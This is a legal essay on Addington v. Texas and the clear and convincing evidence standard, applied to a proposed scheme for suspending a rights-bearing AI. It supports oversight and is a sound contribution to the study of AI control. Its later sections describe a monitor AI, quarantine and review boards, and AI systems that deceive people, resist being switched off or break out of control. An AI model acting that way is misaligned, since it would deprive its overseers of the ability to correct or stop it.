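# How much proof should be needed before a rights-bearing AI is suspended: Addington v. Texas and the clear and convincing evidence standard

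## Standards of proof, civil commitment and the idea of a rights-bearing AI

A standard of proof is how convinced a decision-maker, usually a judge or jury, must be before finding a disputed fact proved. American courts use three standards. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state needs at least the middle one, clear and convincing evidence, before it confines a person indefinitely in a mental hospital.

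A few lawyers and philosophers now ask a related question about machines. Suppose the law recognised an AI system as a person with rights, and an authority wanted to switch it off because it seemed misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers or the public did not want. The evidence might well be uncertain. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that American law could accommodate an off-switch even for an AI with rights, and they draw on the law of mental hospitals and quarantine to show how. They do not claim that any existing system qualifies for such rights, but the legal ideas they borrow are old and fairly precise.

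### The three standards

A tribunal that decides disputed facts will sometimes accept a false claim or reject a true one. Raising the standard of proof makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. The U.S. Supreme Court has said that a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the two sides and reflects how much weight society attaches to the decision. A higher standard does not improve the evidence, so if the evidence stays the same, it can change only how often the tribunal errs and who suffers when it does.

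The ordinary civil standard is preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. It typically applies to disputes over money between private parties. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), for instance, sales representatives for a food distributor sued for unpaid overtime, and the company argued that they were "outside salesmen", who are exempt from overtime pay. The lower courts required the company to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed, explaining that preponderance is the default in American civil litigation because it lets the two sides share the risk of error about equally, and that a wage dispute does not call for a higher standard.

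The standard at the other end is proof beyond reasonable doubt, which prosecutors must meet in criminal cases. It puts almost all the risk of error on society, which accepts that some guilty people will go free. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *In re Winship* (1970) that it would be fundamentally unfair to imprison someone for years on evidence only strong enough to win a civil suit.

Clear and convincing evidence lies between the two. It is typically used in civil suits for fraud, where some jurisdictions make the accuser prove more because the defendant could lose their reputation as well as money. The U.S. Supreme Court has also applied a version of this standard when the government wants to deport someone or strip them of citizenship.

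In the overtime case, the U.S. Supreme Court listed three grounds for departing from the default standard of proof in civil cases. Congress may set a higher standard by statute. The Constitution may require one, as it does for indefinite commitment and for ending a parent's rights over a child. In rare cases, a higher standard may also apply when the government seeks "unusual coercive action" against an individual, something more dramatic than an award of damages. If a statute is silent and no constitutional right is at stake, preponderance usually governs.

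If a legislature gave AI systems rights but did not say how much proof a shutdown required, a high standard would therefore not apply automatically. Lawyers for the AI would have to argue that the Constitution protects it, or that switching it off is coercive in the relevant sense. Both arguments depend on the AI counting as the kind of individual these rules cover.

### The burden of proof

The standard of proof is how much proof is required. The burden of proof is one side's duty to supply that proof, and that side loses if the proof falls short. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), Justice O'Connor noted that "burden of proof" has historically covered two duties, to come forward with evidence and to persuade. Only the duty to persuade matters here.

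The facts of that case show that the burden of proof can decide the outcome. Brian Schaffer had learning disabilities, and his parents rejected the education plan that the public school district drew up for him. They enrolled him in a private school and asked the district to pay for it. After a three-day hearing, an administrative judge thought the evidence was close, held that the parents had the burden of proof, and ruled for the district. A federal court then put the burden on the district. The same administrative judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents.

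The justices eventually put the burden back on the parents, under the usual rule that the party seeking relief must justify it. That rule has exceptions, and courts sometimes hesitate to make a litigant prove facts that only the opponent knows. A regulator might make that argument about the inner workings of an AI. But the U.S. Supreme Court said that this principle is far from universal, and that it is extremely rare to place the entire burden from the outset on the party opposing relief.

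O'Connor also remarked that very few cases are exactly balanced. Under the preponderance standard, the burden of proof is more or less a tie-breaker, so it rarely decides a case. It matters much more under a higher standard, because the side with the burden then loses every case in which its claim is probably true but not proved firmly enough. A "clear and convincing evidence" standard is therefore incomplete until we know who has to produce the evidence. Requiring the state to show by clear and convincing evidence that an AI is dangerous would lead to the opposite result in most doubtful cases from requiring the AI to show, by the same standard, that it is safe.

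### Civil commitment and the process it calls for

Civil commitment is court-ordered confinement of a person in a mental hospital without a criminal conviction. American states base it on two powers. *Parens patriae* (roughly, the state as parent) is the power to care for people whose mental disorder leaves them unable to care for themselves. The police power is the general authority to protect the public, in this case from the dangerous tendencies of some people who are mentally ill.

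Under the Texas law in force at the time of *Addington*, a jury had to find both that the person was mentally ill and that he required hospitalisation for his own welfare and protection or for the protection of others. The purpose of commitment was treatment, not punishment, and the patient had a right to periodic review and to release once he no longer posed a danger. But the confinement was indefinite, and it could be based on a prediction of what the patient might do.

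Suspending a suspect AI fits the police power much better than *parens patriae*, since nobody proposes to shut down a misaligned system mainly for its own good. Alexander and Simon suggest that mandatory retraining could serve the role that psychiatric treatment serves for humans, but they expect it to be controversial and want courts to scrutinise it closely. Where commitment law relies on benefit to the patient, it applies less well to AI than the shared language of dangerousness suggests.

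How much procedure must the state go through before it takes something from a person? The general American test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), and it weighs three factors:

- the private interest that the official action will affect;
- the risk that the procedures in use will take that interest away by mistake, and the probable value of additional or different safeguards;
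- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency reviewed reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, concluded that he was no longer disabled, and wrote to tell him so. He disputed this by letter, but his benefits stopped. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a full hearing first.

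He lost. On the first factor, the justices reasoned that a worker who won later would get full back payment, so the only thing at stake was whether his income continued while he waited. They thought the stakes were higher for people on welfare, whose benefits may be all they have to live on. On the second, they reasoned that the decision rested mostly on routine medical reports, which a live hearing would do little to improve. On the third, they concluded that giving everyone a hearing on demand would cost too much for what it added.

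Alexander and Simon think that this test already roughly covers the AI case. The reasoning in *Mathews* about back payment helps them most, since it allows the state to provide less procedure before a loss that it can make good afterwards. Much of their argument therefore depends on how fully an AI's loss from being switched off can be made good.

### Persons that the state makes and persons that it finds

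The due process guarantees behind *Addington* and *Mathews* protect persons, and AI systems do not currently count as persons. Most legal systems distinguish subjects, which hold rights and duties, from objects, which do not. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025), the law treats AI systems as objects wherever it has ruled on the matter. Several American states have also enacted or proposed statutes that expressly deny AI systems legal personhood. Under such rules, an AI's owner can delete it without having to prove anything.

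The question is still worth asking, partly because the object category may fit future systems badly. Alexander and colleagues point to machines that act with apparent purpose and in ways their owners did not foresee, and ask what courts will do when people try to marry a companion robot or leave it an inheritance. Safety is a more pressing reason. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark have all opposed rights for AI, partly because they worry that rights would make it harder to shut down a dangerous system.

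Alexander and Simon wrote their paper in reply to that worry. They take no position on whether anyone should build systems advanced enough to merit personhood, and they describe their proposal as a plan B in case a ban fails. They also think rights might make shutdown easier in practice, because a capable system that expects fair treatment has less reason to resist than one that expects to be deleted whenever its owner chooses. That is a prediction about systems that do not yet exist, but the question of what proof the law should require matters even to readers who doubt it.

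Their analysis starts by distinguishing corporate persons from natural persons. A corporate person, such as a company, comes into being when the state registers it, and the state may dissolve it. A natural person, such as a human being, exists whether or not the state registers them. A birth certificate records personhood but does not create it, so withdrawing the certificate cannot abolish the person or their fundamental rights. If an AI were only a corporate person, they say, the power to dissolve it would already serve as an off-switch, and the state would have no conflict of rights to resolve. This is a little too quick, since even dissolving a company usually involves some process, and therefore some proof. But the hard case is clearly an AI that the law recognises as a natural person, and "rights-bearing AI" from here on means such a system.

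Alexander and Simon leave lawmakers to decide the final criteria for a rights-bearing AI. Their candidates include the capacity to reason, autonomy, an identity that persists over time, perhaps sentience or consciousness, and moral alignment, by which they mean a robust inclination to act on appropriate moral principles and the ability to keep promises. They add that an "essentially unalignable" system probably would not be considered.

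If an AI must be aligned to have rights, evidence that it is misaligned would support suspending it and also cast doubt on whether it should have had rights in the first place. An authority could then try to avoid a demanding standard of proof by attacking the AI's status instead of proving that it is dangerous. A workable scheme would probably have to settle status separately and in advance, so that a tribunal does not reopen it whenever the AI comes under suspicion.

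### Suspension and deletion

Above all, Alexander and Simon expect such persons to hold a right to continuity of existence, the counterpart of the human right to life. They offer it as a working hypothesis, since no treaty or statute contains it. On their account, it would include rights to keep a persistent state over time, not to be permanently deleted, and to remain a single, unified individual.

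Deletion permanently destroys a system's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it behaves) or its state (roughly, its memory and current condition), so it violates the right to continuity of existence. Suspension stops the system but keeps both, so that someone can restart it. Alexander and Simon conclude that suspension leaves continuity of existence intact, because a suspended AI still has its state, still exists and is still one individual. Suspension does restrict liberty, the right to be active in the world, but governments routinely restrict liberty through quarantine and imprisonment, so long as they follow due process.

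They see no exact human parallel to suspending an AI. A human detainee experiences the detention and loses that part of a finite life, whereas a suspended AI, in their account, experiences nothing and does not age. They also observe that digital systems run on clock cycles and so pause constantly, which makes switching one off just a longer pause than usual.

That seems right about experience but less convincing about loss. Alexander and Simon write that a suspended system does not surrender future opportunities, but an AI restarted after ten years would find that its projects had lapsed and that the people it dealt with had moved on. Their example from current practice also supports them only in part. The AI company Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least the lifetime of the company, which shows that storing weights is affordable, but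 Alexander and Simon's definition of suspension also requires keeping the state.

They accept that their argument is limited because a suspension that becomes permanent is equivalent to deletion. They therefore want regular reviews, and they think it may be reasonable for the government to bear the burden of justifying each continuation. They also do not treat continuity of existence as absolute, since a court could override it where human safety required. But the state would have to use the least restrictive means that works, and deletion would be hard to justify where suspension is enough to remove the danger.

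Classifying suspension as a restriction on liberty does not settle how much proof it requires. Indefinite commitment to a mental hospital also restricts liberty, and in Addington v. Texas the U.S. Supreme Court found preponderance of the evidence too weak a standard for it. Alexander and Simon cite that ruling among their precedents and say that a trial for harm already done would need a higher burden of proof than a preventive review, but they do not set a standard for the preventive review. In such a review, the authority may have only test results and warning signs of future harm. The remaining question is who must prove what, and how firmly, before such a system is suspended.

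## What Addington v. Texas decided and why

Between 1969 and 1975, Texas committed Frank O'Neal Addington to mental hospitals temporarily seven times and indefinitely three times. On 18 December 1975, police arrested him for "assault by threat" against his mother, a misdemeanour, and she petitioned to have him committed indefinitely again. His lawyer, Martha Boston, said that the arrest followed a family argument and that the state replaced the criminal charges with the commitment case, according to the transcript of the 1978 U.S. Supreme Court argument in *Addington v. Texas*.

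### The trial

Texas reserved indefinite commitment for people who had not responded to a shorter stay. The Texas Supreme Court explained in *State v. Turner* (1977) that a court could first order up to ninety days in hospital. A petition for indefinite commitment then had to state that the person had recently spent at least sixty days there, and a physician had to have examined them within the previous fifteen days. The person was entitled to a lawyer and a jury.

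Addington's jury heard six days of evidence. The state showed that he had serious delusions, had often threatened to injure his parents and others, had been involved in several assaults while in hospital, and had caused substantial damage to his own apartment and his parents' home. He disputed none of this and conceded that he had a mental illness. Two psychiatrists diagnosed psychotic schizophrenia and thought he was probably dangerous to himself and to others. They wanted him in a closed ward because he had refused outpatient treatment and had escaped from mental hospitals several times. Addington offered testimony from a social worker and a psychologist, and tried to show that there was no substantial basis for calling him dangerous.

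The two sides therefore agreed about what Addington had done and disagreed about what he would do. In a hearing about a suspect AI, engineers could easily likewise agree on how the system behaved in a test and disagree about what that behaviour predicts.

The judge asked the jury to decide, on "clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence", whether Addington was mentally ill and whether he required hospitalisation. Addington's lawyer objected that the judge should have required proof beyond reasonable doubt. The jury answered yes to both questions, and the judge committed Addington to Austin State Hospital indefinitely.

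### Three Texas courts and three standards

The Texas Mental Health Code did not specify a standard of proof, so judges chose different ones. In October 1976, an appeals court in Waco approved preponderance of the evidence for indefinite commitments. A week later, an appeals court in Austin required proof beyond reasonable doubt in the case of Dan Turner, another patient diagnosed with paranoid schizophrenia.

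Justice Shannon of the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas explained the Austin decision in *Turner v. State* (1976). Courts in other states had reasoned that because psychiatry is not an exact science, requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt would burden the state too heavily. Shannon wrote that if psychiatry is inexact, courts should instead take greater care before committing someone indefinitely, and so demand more proof. He accepted that the state had a strong interest in treating ill people and detaining dangerous ones. But the patient might lose his liberty forever and would carry a social and economic stigma, and what the state had to prove was "somewhat nebulous and speculative".

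Addington's appeal went to a third appeals court, the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas in Beaumont, which adopted this reasoning in a short opinion, *Addington v. State* (1977). The judges found the facts nearly identical to Turner's, reversed the commitment and sent the case back to the trial court.

The Texas Supreme Court then overruled both decisions. In *Turner*, it held that preponderance of the evidence was enough. It doubted that the state could ever prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a particular person would be dangerous. It also thought that commitment differed from a criminal conviction because patients had rights to treatment, review and release. On the middle standard, the court said that Texas courts reviewed evidence in only two ways and that "clear and convincing" was merely another way of requiring factually sufficient evidence.

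Fifteen days later, in *State v. Addington* (1977), the Texas Supreme Court applied that ruling to Addington without hearing oral argument. It held that the trial judge's instruction was a harmless error, because it had required the state to prove more than the law demanded, and reinstated the commitment. Three courts had now applied three standards of proof to the same six-day trial: the trial judge required clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence, the first appeals court required proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the Texas Supreme Court required a preponderance of the evidence.

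When the U.S. Supreme Court heard the case in November 1978, Addington had spent almost three years on a locked ward and, according to his lawyer, Boston, had received twenty-two electroshock treatments. Boston asked the justices to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. James Hury, for Texas, defended the preponderance of the evidence standard. Joel Klein, for the American Psychiatric Association, asked them not to set a constitutional standard, so that each state could choose its own. Nobody argued mainly for the middle standard, clear and convincing evidence, although Boston recognised that the justices might settle on it.

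The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Addington v. Texas* on 30 April 1979. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote the opinion for all eight justices who took part.

### Why preponderance of the evidence is too low

Burger weighed the individual's interest in avoiding indefinite confinement against the state's interest in committing people under a particular standard of proof. The dispute was about what Texas gained by committing people on weaker proof, as nobody doubted that it had good reasons to hospitalise some people who are ill and dangerous.

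On the individual's side, Burger put loss of liberty first. The Court had repeatedly held that commitment for any purpose takes away enough liberty to require due process. He also counted the social consequences of a public finding that someone is mentally ill and probably dangerous. He said the label, whether stigma or something else, mattered less than recognising that the impact can be very significant. At the argument, Boston had given the example of a former patient who must explain a three-year gap in his employment history to potential employers.

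Burger observed that Texas had no interest in confining people who were not mentally ill or who posed no danger. A preponderance standard risks confining more of them, so he found it at least unclear that the state gained anything from it. But a lower standard also lets the state commit more people who are ill and dangerous, even when their cases are hard to prove. Burger gave that benefit proper weight only later, when he explained why the criminal standard was too high.

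Burger worried in particular that people who are merely odd would be committed. Everyone behaves abnormally at times, and some observers might see a symptom in behaviour that is within the normal range. A jury might commit someone because of a few isolated incidents. Burger thought a higher standard of proof would impress on jurors how serious their decision was, and so perhaps reduce the number of inappropriate commitments. The same worry applies fairly directly to AI systems, which produce a lot of output, some of it strange, and whose critics can pick out the strangest examples.

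Burger concluded that the individual should not have to share the risk of error equally with society when a mistake could hurt that person much more than the state. The argument against the preponderance standard rests mostly on that comparison. It is plausible for one patient, who loses almost everything if confined and endangers a few people if released. It may not hold for an AI that could harm a great many people at once, so anyone who applies *Addington* to AI has to defend the comparison again.

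Burger acknowledged that he knew little about how the choice of standard affects decisions in practice. He had found no study comparing how juries apply all three standards, and he suspected that people understand the middle one least well. Only two states then allowed commitment on a preponderance of the evidence, and he thought they did so because they believed the standards tend to produce comparable results, not because they lacked concern. He still thought the choice mattered, partly because a standard of proof expresses how much a society values liberty.

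### Why the criminal standard is not required

Boston's best precedent was *In re Winship*, the 1970 ruling that required proof beyond reasonable doubt before a court found a child delinquent. The justices had refused to let the state avoid that standard by calling the proceedings civil and its intentions good, and Texas was now making much the same argument about commitment. Burger answered that a delinquency hearing, like a criminal trial, decides whether the accused committed the act, and he gave several reasons for treating commitment differently.

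The first is that commitment is not punishment, because Texas confined patients only to treat them. Burger also noted that the criminal standard had historically been reserved for criminal cases and was part of the criminal law's moral force, so he hesitated to extend it to other proceedings.

He also thought a wrongful commitment was easier to correct than a wrongful conviction, because professionals observe and review the patient, and family and friends stay interested. Texas law makes this a little less reassuring. Boston told the Court that the hospital had to examine each patient at least every six months, but that a patient could petition for re-examination only after a year, and then only every two years. Correcting a mistake therefore depended heavily on hospital staff, whose profession had supplied the evidence for the commitment.

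Staff can learn from a committed patient's behaviour that the original diagnosis was wrong. A suspended AI does nothing, so a wrongful suspension produces no new evidence that could expose the mistake unless engineers examine the system's stored weights or run it again under controlled conditions.

Burger's next reason was that wrongful release can be bad for the person released. Criminal law tolerates some wrongful acquittals, and a guilty defendant benefits from one. Klein told the justices that a seriously ill person does not benefit from going home untreated. Burger agreed that someone with a debilitating mental illness who needs treatment is "neither wholly at liberty nor free of stigma", even outside a hospital. He therefore denied that it is much better for an ill person to go free than for a healthy one to be committed. Boston had objected that this kind of reasoning assumes the person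 is ill, which is one of the things the hearing must decide. Her objection is sound as far as it goes, but Burger was comparing how bad each mistake is, not judging which one a court had made in a given case.

#### The fallibility of psychiatric diagnosis

Burger gave the most space to a reason about the evidence itself, which is also the reason that matters most for AI. His argument has five steps.

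1. A criminal trial asks what the accused did. A commitment hearing may begin with such facts, but the decision turns on what they mean: whether the person is ill, whether he is likely to be dangerous, and whether he needs confined therapy.
2. Experts must interpret those facts, and their interpretations are uncertain. Diagnosis rests largely on medical "impressions", which the psychiatrist forms by subjective analysis and filters through experience. It is often very difficult to reach a definite conclusion about a particular patient.
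3. Doctors themselves work to a standard of "reasonable medical certainty". If a trained psychiatrist has trouble with the idea of proof beyond reasonable doubt, a juror or judge who must rely on that psychiatrist will have trouble too.
4. The criminal standard could therefore force juries to reject commitment for many patients who desperately need care. Burger saw "a serious question" whether a state could ever prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone is both mentally ill and likely to be dangerous.
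5. The Constitution does not require a standard that may completely undercut the state's legitimate efforts. Even the criminal standard is a compromise between what prosecutors can prove and what protects the accused, since it does not require proof beyond all doubt.

Burger argued that a standard which the available evidence could almost never meet would in practice abolish commitment, and that the Constitution does not demand this. He did not claim that uncertain evidence makes confinement more acceptable in itself.

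The argument's strength depends largely on steps 3 and 4, both of which the lawyers had disputed. Boston pointed out that a jury does not need each witness to be certain, because it considers all the evidence together, including eyewitness accounts of what the person did. She also said that Texas already asked juries to make predictions by the criminal standard. In capital cases, the jury had to decide beyond reasonable doubt whether there was a probability that the defendant would commit further violence. A recent Texas statute on people with intellectual disabilities required the same standard of proof that the person posed a substantial risk of injury or could not meet basic physical needs. When a justice asked Hury whether the state could meet the criminal standard in commitment cases, he conceded that several states were already doing so.

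A justice also raised with Hury the argument that Shannon had made in Austin, that psychiatrists tend to over-predict danger, so unreliable evidence might be a reason against taking away someone's liberty. Hury replied that this opposite argument was equally valid. Klein said that psychiatrists' predictions of danger were reasonably reliable in the short term and very unreliable over five to ten years. A justice suggested that under a low standard, 30 or 40 per cent of the people committed might not belong in hospital. Klein accepted this only if the test was physical violence, and added that such people might still be very ill and need help.

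When evidence is unreliable, a low standard of proof confines many people who are not dangerous, and a high standard releases many who are. The fallibility argument establishes that a very high standard has a drawback, but not that the drawback is too great. For that, Burger relied on his other reasons, especially the claim that untreated illness is bad for the patient. A wrongly released AI would not be suffering from an untreated illness, so the case against a very high standard has to rest on public safety, which may be a stronger or weaker ground depending on how much harm the system could do.

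#### How the standard of proof affects what the state tries to prove

Klein also worried that a high constitutional standard would lead states to rely on past violence in commitment hearings, because it is relatively easy to prove, and to neglect people who were destroying their own lives without attacking anyone. Wisconsin already required proof of past acts beyond a reasonable doubt. Burger did not take up this concern at length.

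In Addington's own case, Klein agreed that Texas could have proved Addington's past threats and acts beyond a reasonable doubt. But he said the state could not prove to that standard that, without treatment, Addington's condition would deteriorate and his violence would increase.

One justice raised a related puzzle about a state that required proof beyond reasonable doubt of mental illness, a past act of violence, and the patient's best interest. Boston accepted that this law would be constitutional. The justice then supposed that the state also had to prove future danger, but only by clear and convincing evidence. This would protect patients better, since the state would have to prove more, yet on Boston's view it would make the law unconstitutional. She accepted this consequence because she thought the state should have to prove beyond reasonable doubt every element required for a total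 loss of liberty.

A regulator could face the same choice. If a statute allowed suspension only after an AI had caused harm, the authority could often meet a very demanding standard of proof, but it would have to wait for the harm. Allowing suspension on a prediction would let the authority act earlier, though it would rarely be as sure.

### What the ruling requires of the states

The holding covers only civil proceedings under state law to commit someone involuntarily and indefinitely to a state mental hospital. In these cases, the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to take away liberty without due process of law, requires the state to prove its case by at least clear and convincing evidence. This standard is a minimum, and each state is free to require more.

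The trial judge in Texas had added the word "unequivocal", and the justices decided that states may use it but need not. Burger wrote that the word, taken by itself, means proof that leaves no doubt, which comes close to the criminal standard or even exceeds it. The justices had earlier approved the longer phrase, "clear, unequivocal, and convincing", in cases about deportation and loss of citizenship. Burger explained that the issues in those cases were basically factual and could be proved objectively, and that the consequences for the person were unusually drastic.

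Serious consequences for the individual therefore raise the standard of proof, while the difficulty of proving the disputed issue limits how high the Constitution requires it to be. These two considerations do not determine an exact standard. Burger said that the middle standard "strikes a fair balance" and supported this with a survey of what states were already doing. The table shows his count and the ruling's consequences for each group.

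| Standard for civil commitment | States using it in 1979 | After *Addington* |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | Mississippi by statute, Texas by court ruling | Too low for indefinite commitment |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 20 | Meets the minimum |
| Clear, cogent and convincing evidence | 3 | Permitted |
| Clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence | 2 | Permitted |
| Proof beyond reasonable doubt | 8 by statute; courts in Massachusetts, New Hampshire, Minnesota and the District of Columbia | Permitted but not required |

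Half the states thus used some version of the middle standard. A substantial group used the criminal standard, which casts doubt on the suggestion that no state could ever meet it. Burger replied that those states' choice gave no assurance that other states needed the stricter standard or could adapt to it, and that a federal system should let states try different solutions.

A state still needs at least clear and convincing evidence to commit someone indefinitely in an ordinary civil case, and it may choose to require more. But in *Jones v. United States* (1983), the Court accepted the lower preponderance standard for committing people found not guilty of a crime by reason of insanity.

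The ruling did not help Addington himself. The justices set aside the Texas judgment and left the Texas Supreme Court to choose a standard at or above the minimum they had set. That court adopted clear and convincing evidence in *State v. Addington* in October 1979, defining it as proof that produces in the judge or jury "a firm belief or conviction" that the allegations are true. Such proof must outweigh the opposing evidence by more than a little, but it need not be unequivocal or undisputed. Addington's jury had already found against him under a stricter instruction, so the court upheld his commitment without a new trial.

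### Parental rights and overtime pay

Three years later, in *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the justices extended the rule beyond psychiatric commitment. John and Annie Santosky faced losing their legal rights as parents in a neglect case that began in 1973. New York required only a "fair preponderance of the evidence" to end those rights. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for five justices, held that due process requires at least clear and convincing evidence before a state severs a parent's rights "completely and irrevocably". As in *Addington*, states could require more proof.

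The legal background resembled that of 1979. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, thirty-five states already required more than a preponderance of the evidence before ending parental rights, and Congress had required proof beyond a reasonable doubt in the Indian Child Welfare Act of 1978. But the justices were no longer united. Burger, who had written *Addington*, joined Justice William Rehnquist's dissent, as did Justices Byron White and Sandra Day O'Connor. The split shows that the Court's agreement on the standard of proof for committing people to mental hospitals had not settled how far the principle extended.

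*Santosky* bears on whether deleting an AI should require more proof than suspending one. Ending parental rights is permanent, whereas a committed patient can be released, yet the justices set the same constitutional minimum for both. On this precedent, a lawyer arguing that deletion is worse than suspension and therefore requires proof beyond reasonable doubt could not cite a constitutional rule that irreversible losses always require the criminal standard. The lawyer could cite the higher standard Congress set for ending parental rights in Native American families, but that was a choice by legislators.

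*E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera*, the 2025 case about overtime pay, shows the limits of extending *Addington*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh cited *Addington* and *Santosky* as his two examples of cases in which due process requires more than a preponderance of the evidence. He then rejected three non-constitutional arguments for a higher standard, all of which could be raised again in a dispute about AI.

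The employees first argued that fair wages serve the whole public, not only the workers who sue. Kavanaugh replied that laws against workplace discrimination also serve an important public interest, and courts apply the preponderance standard to them. The employees also pointed out that workers cannot waive their right to overtime. Kavanaugh thought this had no bearing on the standard of proof. Criminal defendants can waive their right to a trial, yet prosecutors who go to trial must meet the highest standard, while some labour rights that nobody can waive are subject to preponderance. Finally, the employees argued that the employer controls much of the evidence and that workers may be poor. The U.S. Supreme Court found the same imbalance in discrimination cases, where preponderance also applies.

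An advocate for a rights-bearing AI therefore could not obtain a higher standard of proof just by showing that the AI's rights are important, that it cannot give them away, or that its developer holds the relevant records. The advocate would still need a statute, a constitutional right or an unusually coercive act. Justice Neil Gorsuch added in a concurring opinion that where a statute is silent, courts look to the legal background against which Congress legislated. A new kind of legal person would have little such background, and the default civil standard would be hard to displace.

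### The 2025 executive order

In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Ending Crime and Disorder on America's Streets* (White House, 2025), that calls for wider use of civil commitment and presents it as a way to move homeless people into long-term institutions. The order directs the Attorney General to seek, "in appropriate cases", the reversal of judicial precedents that impede this policy. It also directs officials to help states adopt "maximally flexible" commitment standards, and to consider giving priority for some federal grants to states that move into treatment people who are a danger to others or who live on the streets and cannot care for themselves.

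The order does not mention *Addington* or any standard of proof. The phrase "maximally flexible" seems to refer mainly to who qualifies for commitment, not to how firmly the state must prove that someone does. Still, the instruction about precedents is broad enough to include a ruling that makes commitment harder to obtain. On the day of the signing, the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund and five other groups responded with *National Disability Groups Condemn Executive Order Taking Away Civil Liberties* (2025), which singled out the clause on precedents.

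A state could commit many more people without violating *Addington*. The justices left the criteria for commitment largely to the states in 1979, so a legislature might replace a requirement of danger to others with a requirement that the person cannot care for himself. The state would still need clear and convincing evidence, but of something easier to prove. Likewise, if a statute allowed suspension of any AI that had ever departed from its developer's instructions, an authority could often prove this by clear and convincing evidence, or even beyond a reasonable doubt, and the standard of proof would protect the AI very little.

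Lowering the standard itself would be much harder. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to End Crime and Disorder* (2025), a fact sheet on the order, the Attorney General is to "reverse judicial precedents", but an Attorney General can only ask courts to do that. Because *Addington* interprets the Constitution, neither Congress nor a state legislature can undo it by ordinary statute, and lower courts must follow it unless the Supreme Court overrules it. Six months before the order, all nine justices had joined the overtime opinion, which cites *Addington* as an example of what due process requires.

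## The case for clear and convincing evidence before an AI is suspended

*Addington* (1979) covers people who face indefinite commitment to a state mental hospital. To extend it to AI systems, a lawyer would first need a hearing that resembles a commitment hearing. Alexander and Simon have sketched one but do not say how much proof it should require. The argument for clear and convincing evidence therefore has to combine their scheme with the reasoning in *Addington*, and its strength depends on how well the two fit together.

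### A hearing for a suspect AI

The scheme begins before the AI has harmed anyone. A trusted AI with no legal rights of its own would monitor the rights-bearing ones and quickly disable any that met set indicators of risk. Alexander and Simon suggest using something like Scientist AI, a design by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that solves problems well but has few goals of its own and few ways to act on the world. The monitor would do police work under limits like those on the police. Every rights-bearing AI would also promise to report itself if its internal monitoring detected dangerous goals.

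Disabling the AI puts it in temporary quarantine. A board of humans and AI persons then reviews the case under public rules, with a right of appeal, and either restores the AI or keeps it inactive with its weights and state intact. Because an inactive AI cannot speak for itself, each AI would choose an agent in advance, either a human or a specialised AI. The government would keep a register of these agents, as governments do for incapacitated people, and the board would appoint one for any AI that had none. Another option is to hold the review in a virtual space where the AI could take part, though an AI that might break out could not safely attend.

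If the board keeps the AI inactive, the case returns for regular review. Each time, the government might have to survey recent alignment research and show that no technique would fix the system without damaging its autonomy, to justify keeping it inactive. Lawmakers could also require the government to spend a certain amount each year on research meant to return quarantined AIs to society.

Alexander and Simon only hint at how firmly the government must prove its case at the first, preventive review. They say a trial for harm already done would need a higher burden, because the AI could face destruction. If that trial used the criminal standard, the preventive review would use a lower one, either clear and convincing evidence or preponderance of the evidence. They expect that the reliance on predictions may be the most controversial part of the system. The American precedents they offer are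 disputed: software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, a Chicago police list of people likely to be involved in violence, statutes that prolong the confinement of sexually violent offenders, and no-fly lists.

A rights-bearing AI is a natural person, so due process should protect it. Suspension takes away its liberty. The board's order is civil and preventive, like a commitment order, and has no fixed end. *Addington* requires at least clear and convincing evidence before a state imposes that kind of order on a human being, so the government should need at least as much to suspend an AI.

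The board can renew its order at every review, so the order's being temporary, as Alexander and Simon describe it, is a weak reason to require less proof. Texas hospitals also had to re-examine patients at least every six months, and the justices still treated the confinement as indefinite. The initial quarantine may well need less proof, since it is an emergency pause of a few days.

### What the tribunal would have to find

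Texas could commit Addington only if the jury found him both mentally ill and in need of hospitalisation. By analogy, a tribunal would have to find both that an AI is misaligned and that it has the capability and access to do serious harm. Alexander and Simon mention only indicators of risk, so this two-part requirement is an inference from commitment law.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), by a law professor and a philosopher, gives the pair some independent support. It identifies three features of an AI that could end up in catastrophic conflict with people: its goals conflict with theirs, it can reason strategically, and it has at least moderate power. Strategic reasoning includes planning, working out what others believe, understanding its own situation and deceiving people. An AI without it would not foresee an attempt to switch it off, so people could probably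 stop it easily. For a tribunal's purposes, strategic reasoning is therefore part of the capability to do harm.

Misalignment alone is not enough to justify suspending an AI, because it comes in degrees. Salib and Goldstein expect a company to want to replace an AI whose goals overlap with its own by 40 per cent if it could have one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. They also observe that buyers and sellers are misaligned in the same sense, since each pursues their own interests. If any conflict of goals justified suspension, hardly any AI would be safe from it. Burger had a similar worry in Addington, that people might be committed for behaviour that was merely unusual.

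High capability alone is also not enough evidence to suspend a system, since developers say they want to build highly capable systems with good goals. Salib and Goldstein call a system low-power if people can reliably control it whatever its goals, and high-power if it could reliably overpower humanity. A tribunal is useful only for systems between the two, because there is no urgent need to suspend a low-power system and a high-power system could ignore the order.

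The two findings require different evidence. Engineers can test what a system can do and check records to see which accounts, networks and machines it can reach, but they usually have to infer its goals from its behaviour. In *Addington*, the patient conceded his illness but disputed the danger. In an AI case, both sides might agree that the system could do great harm but disagree about whether anything is wrong with it.

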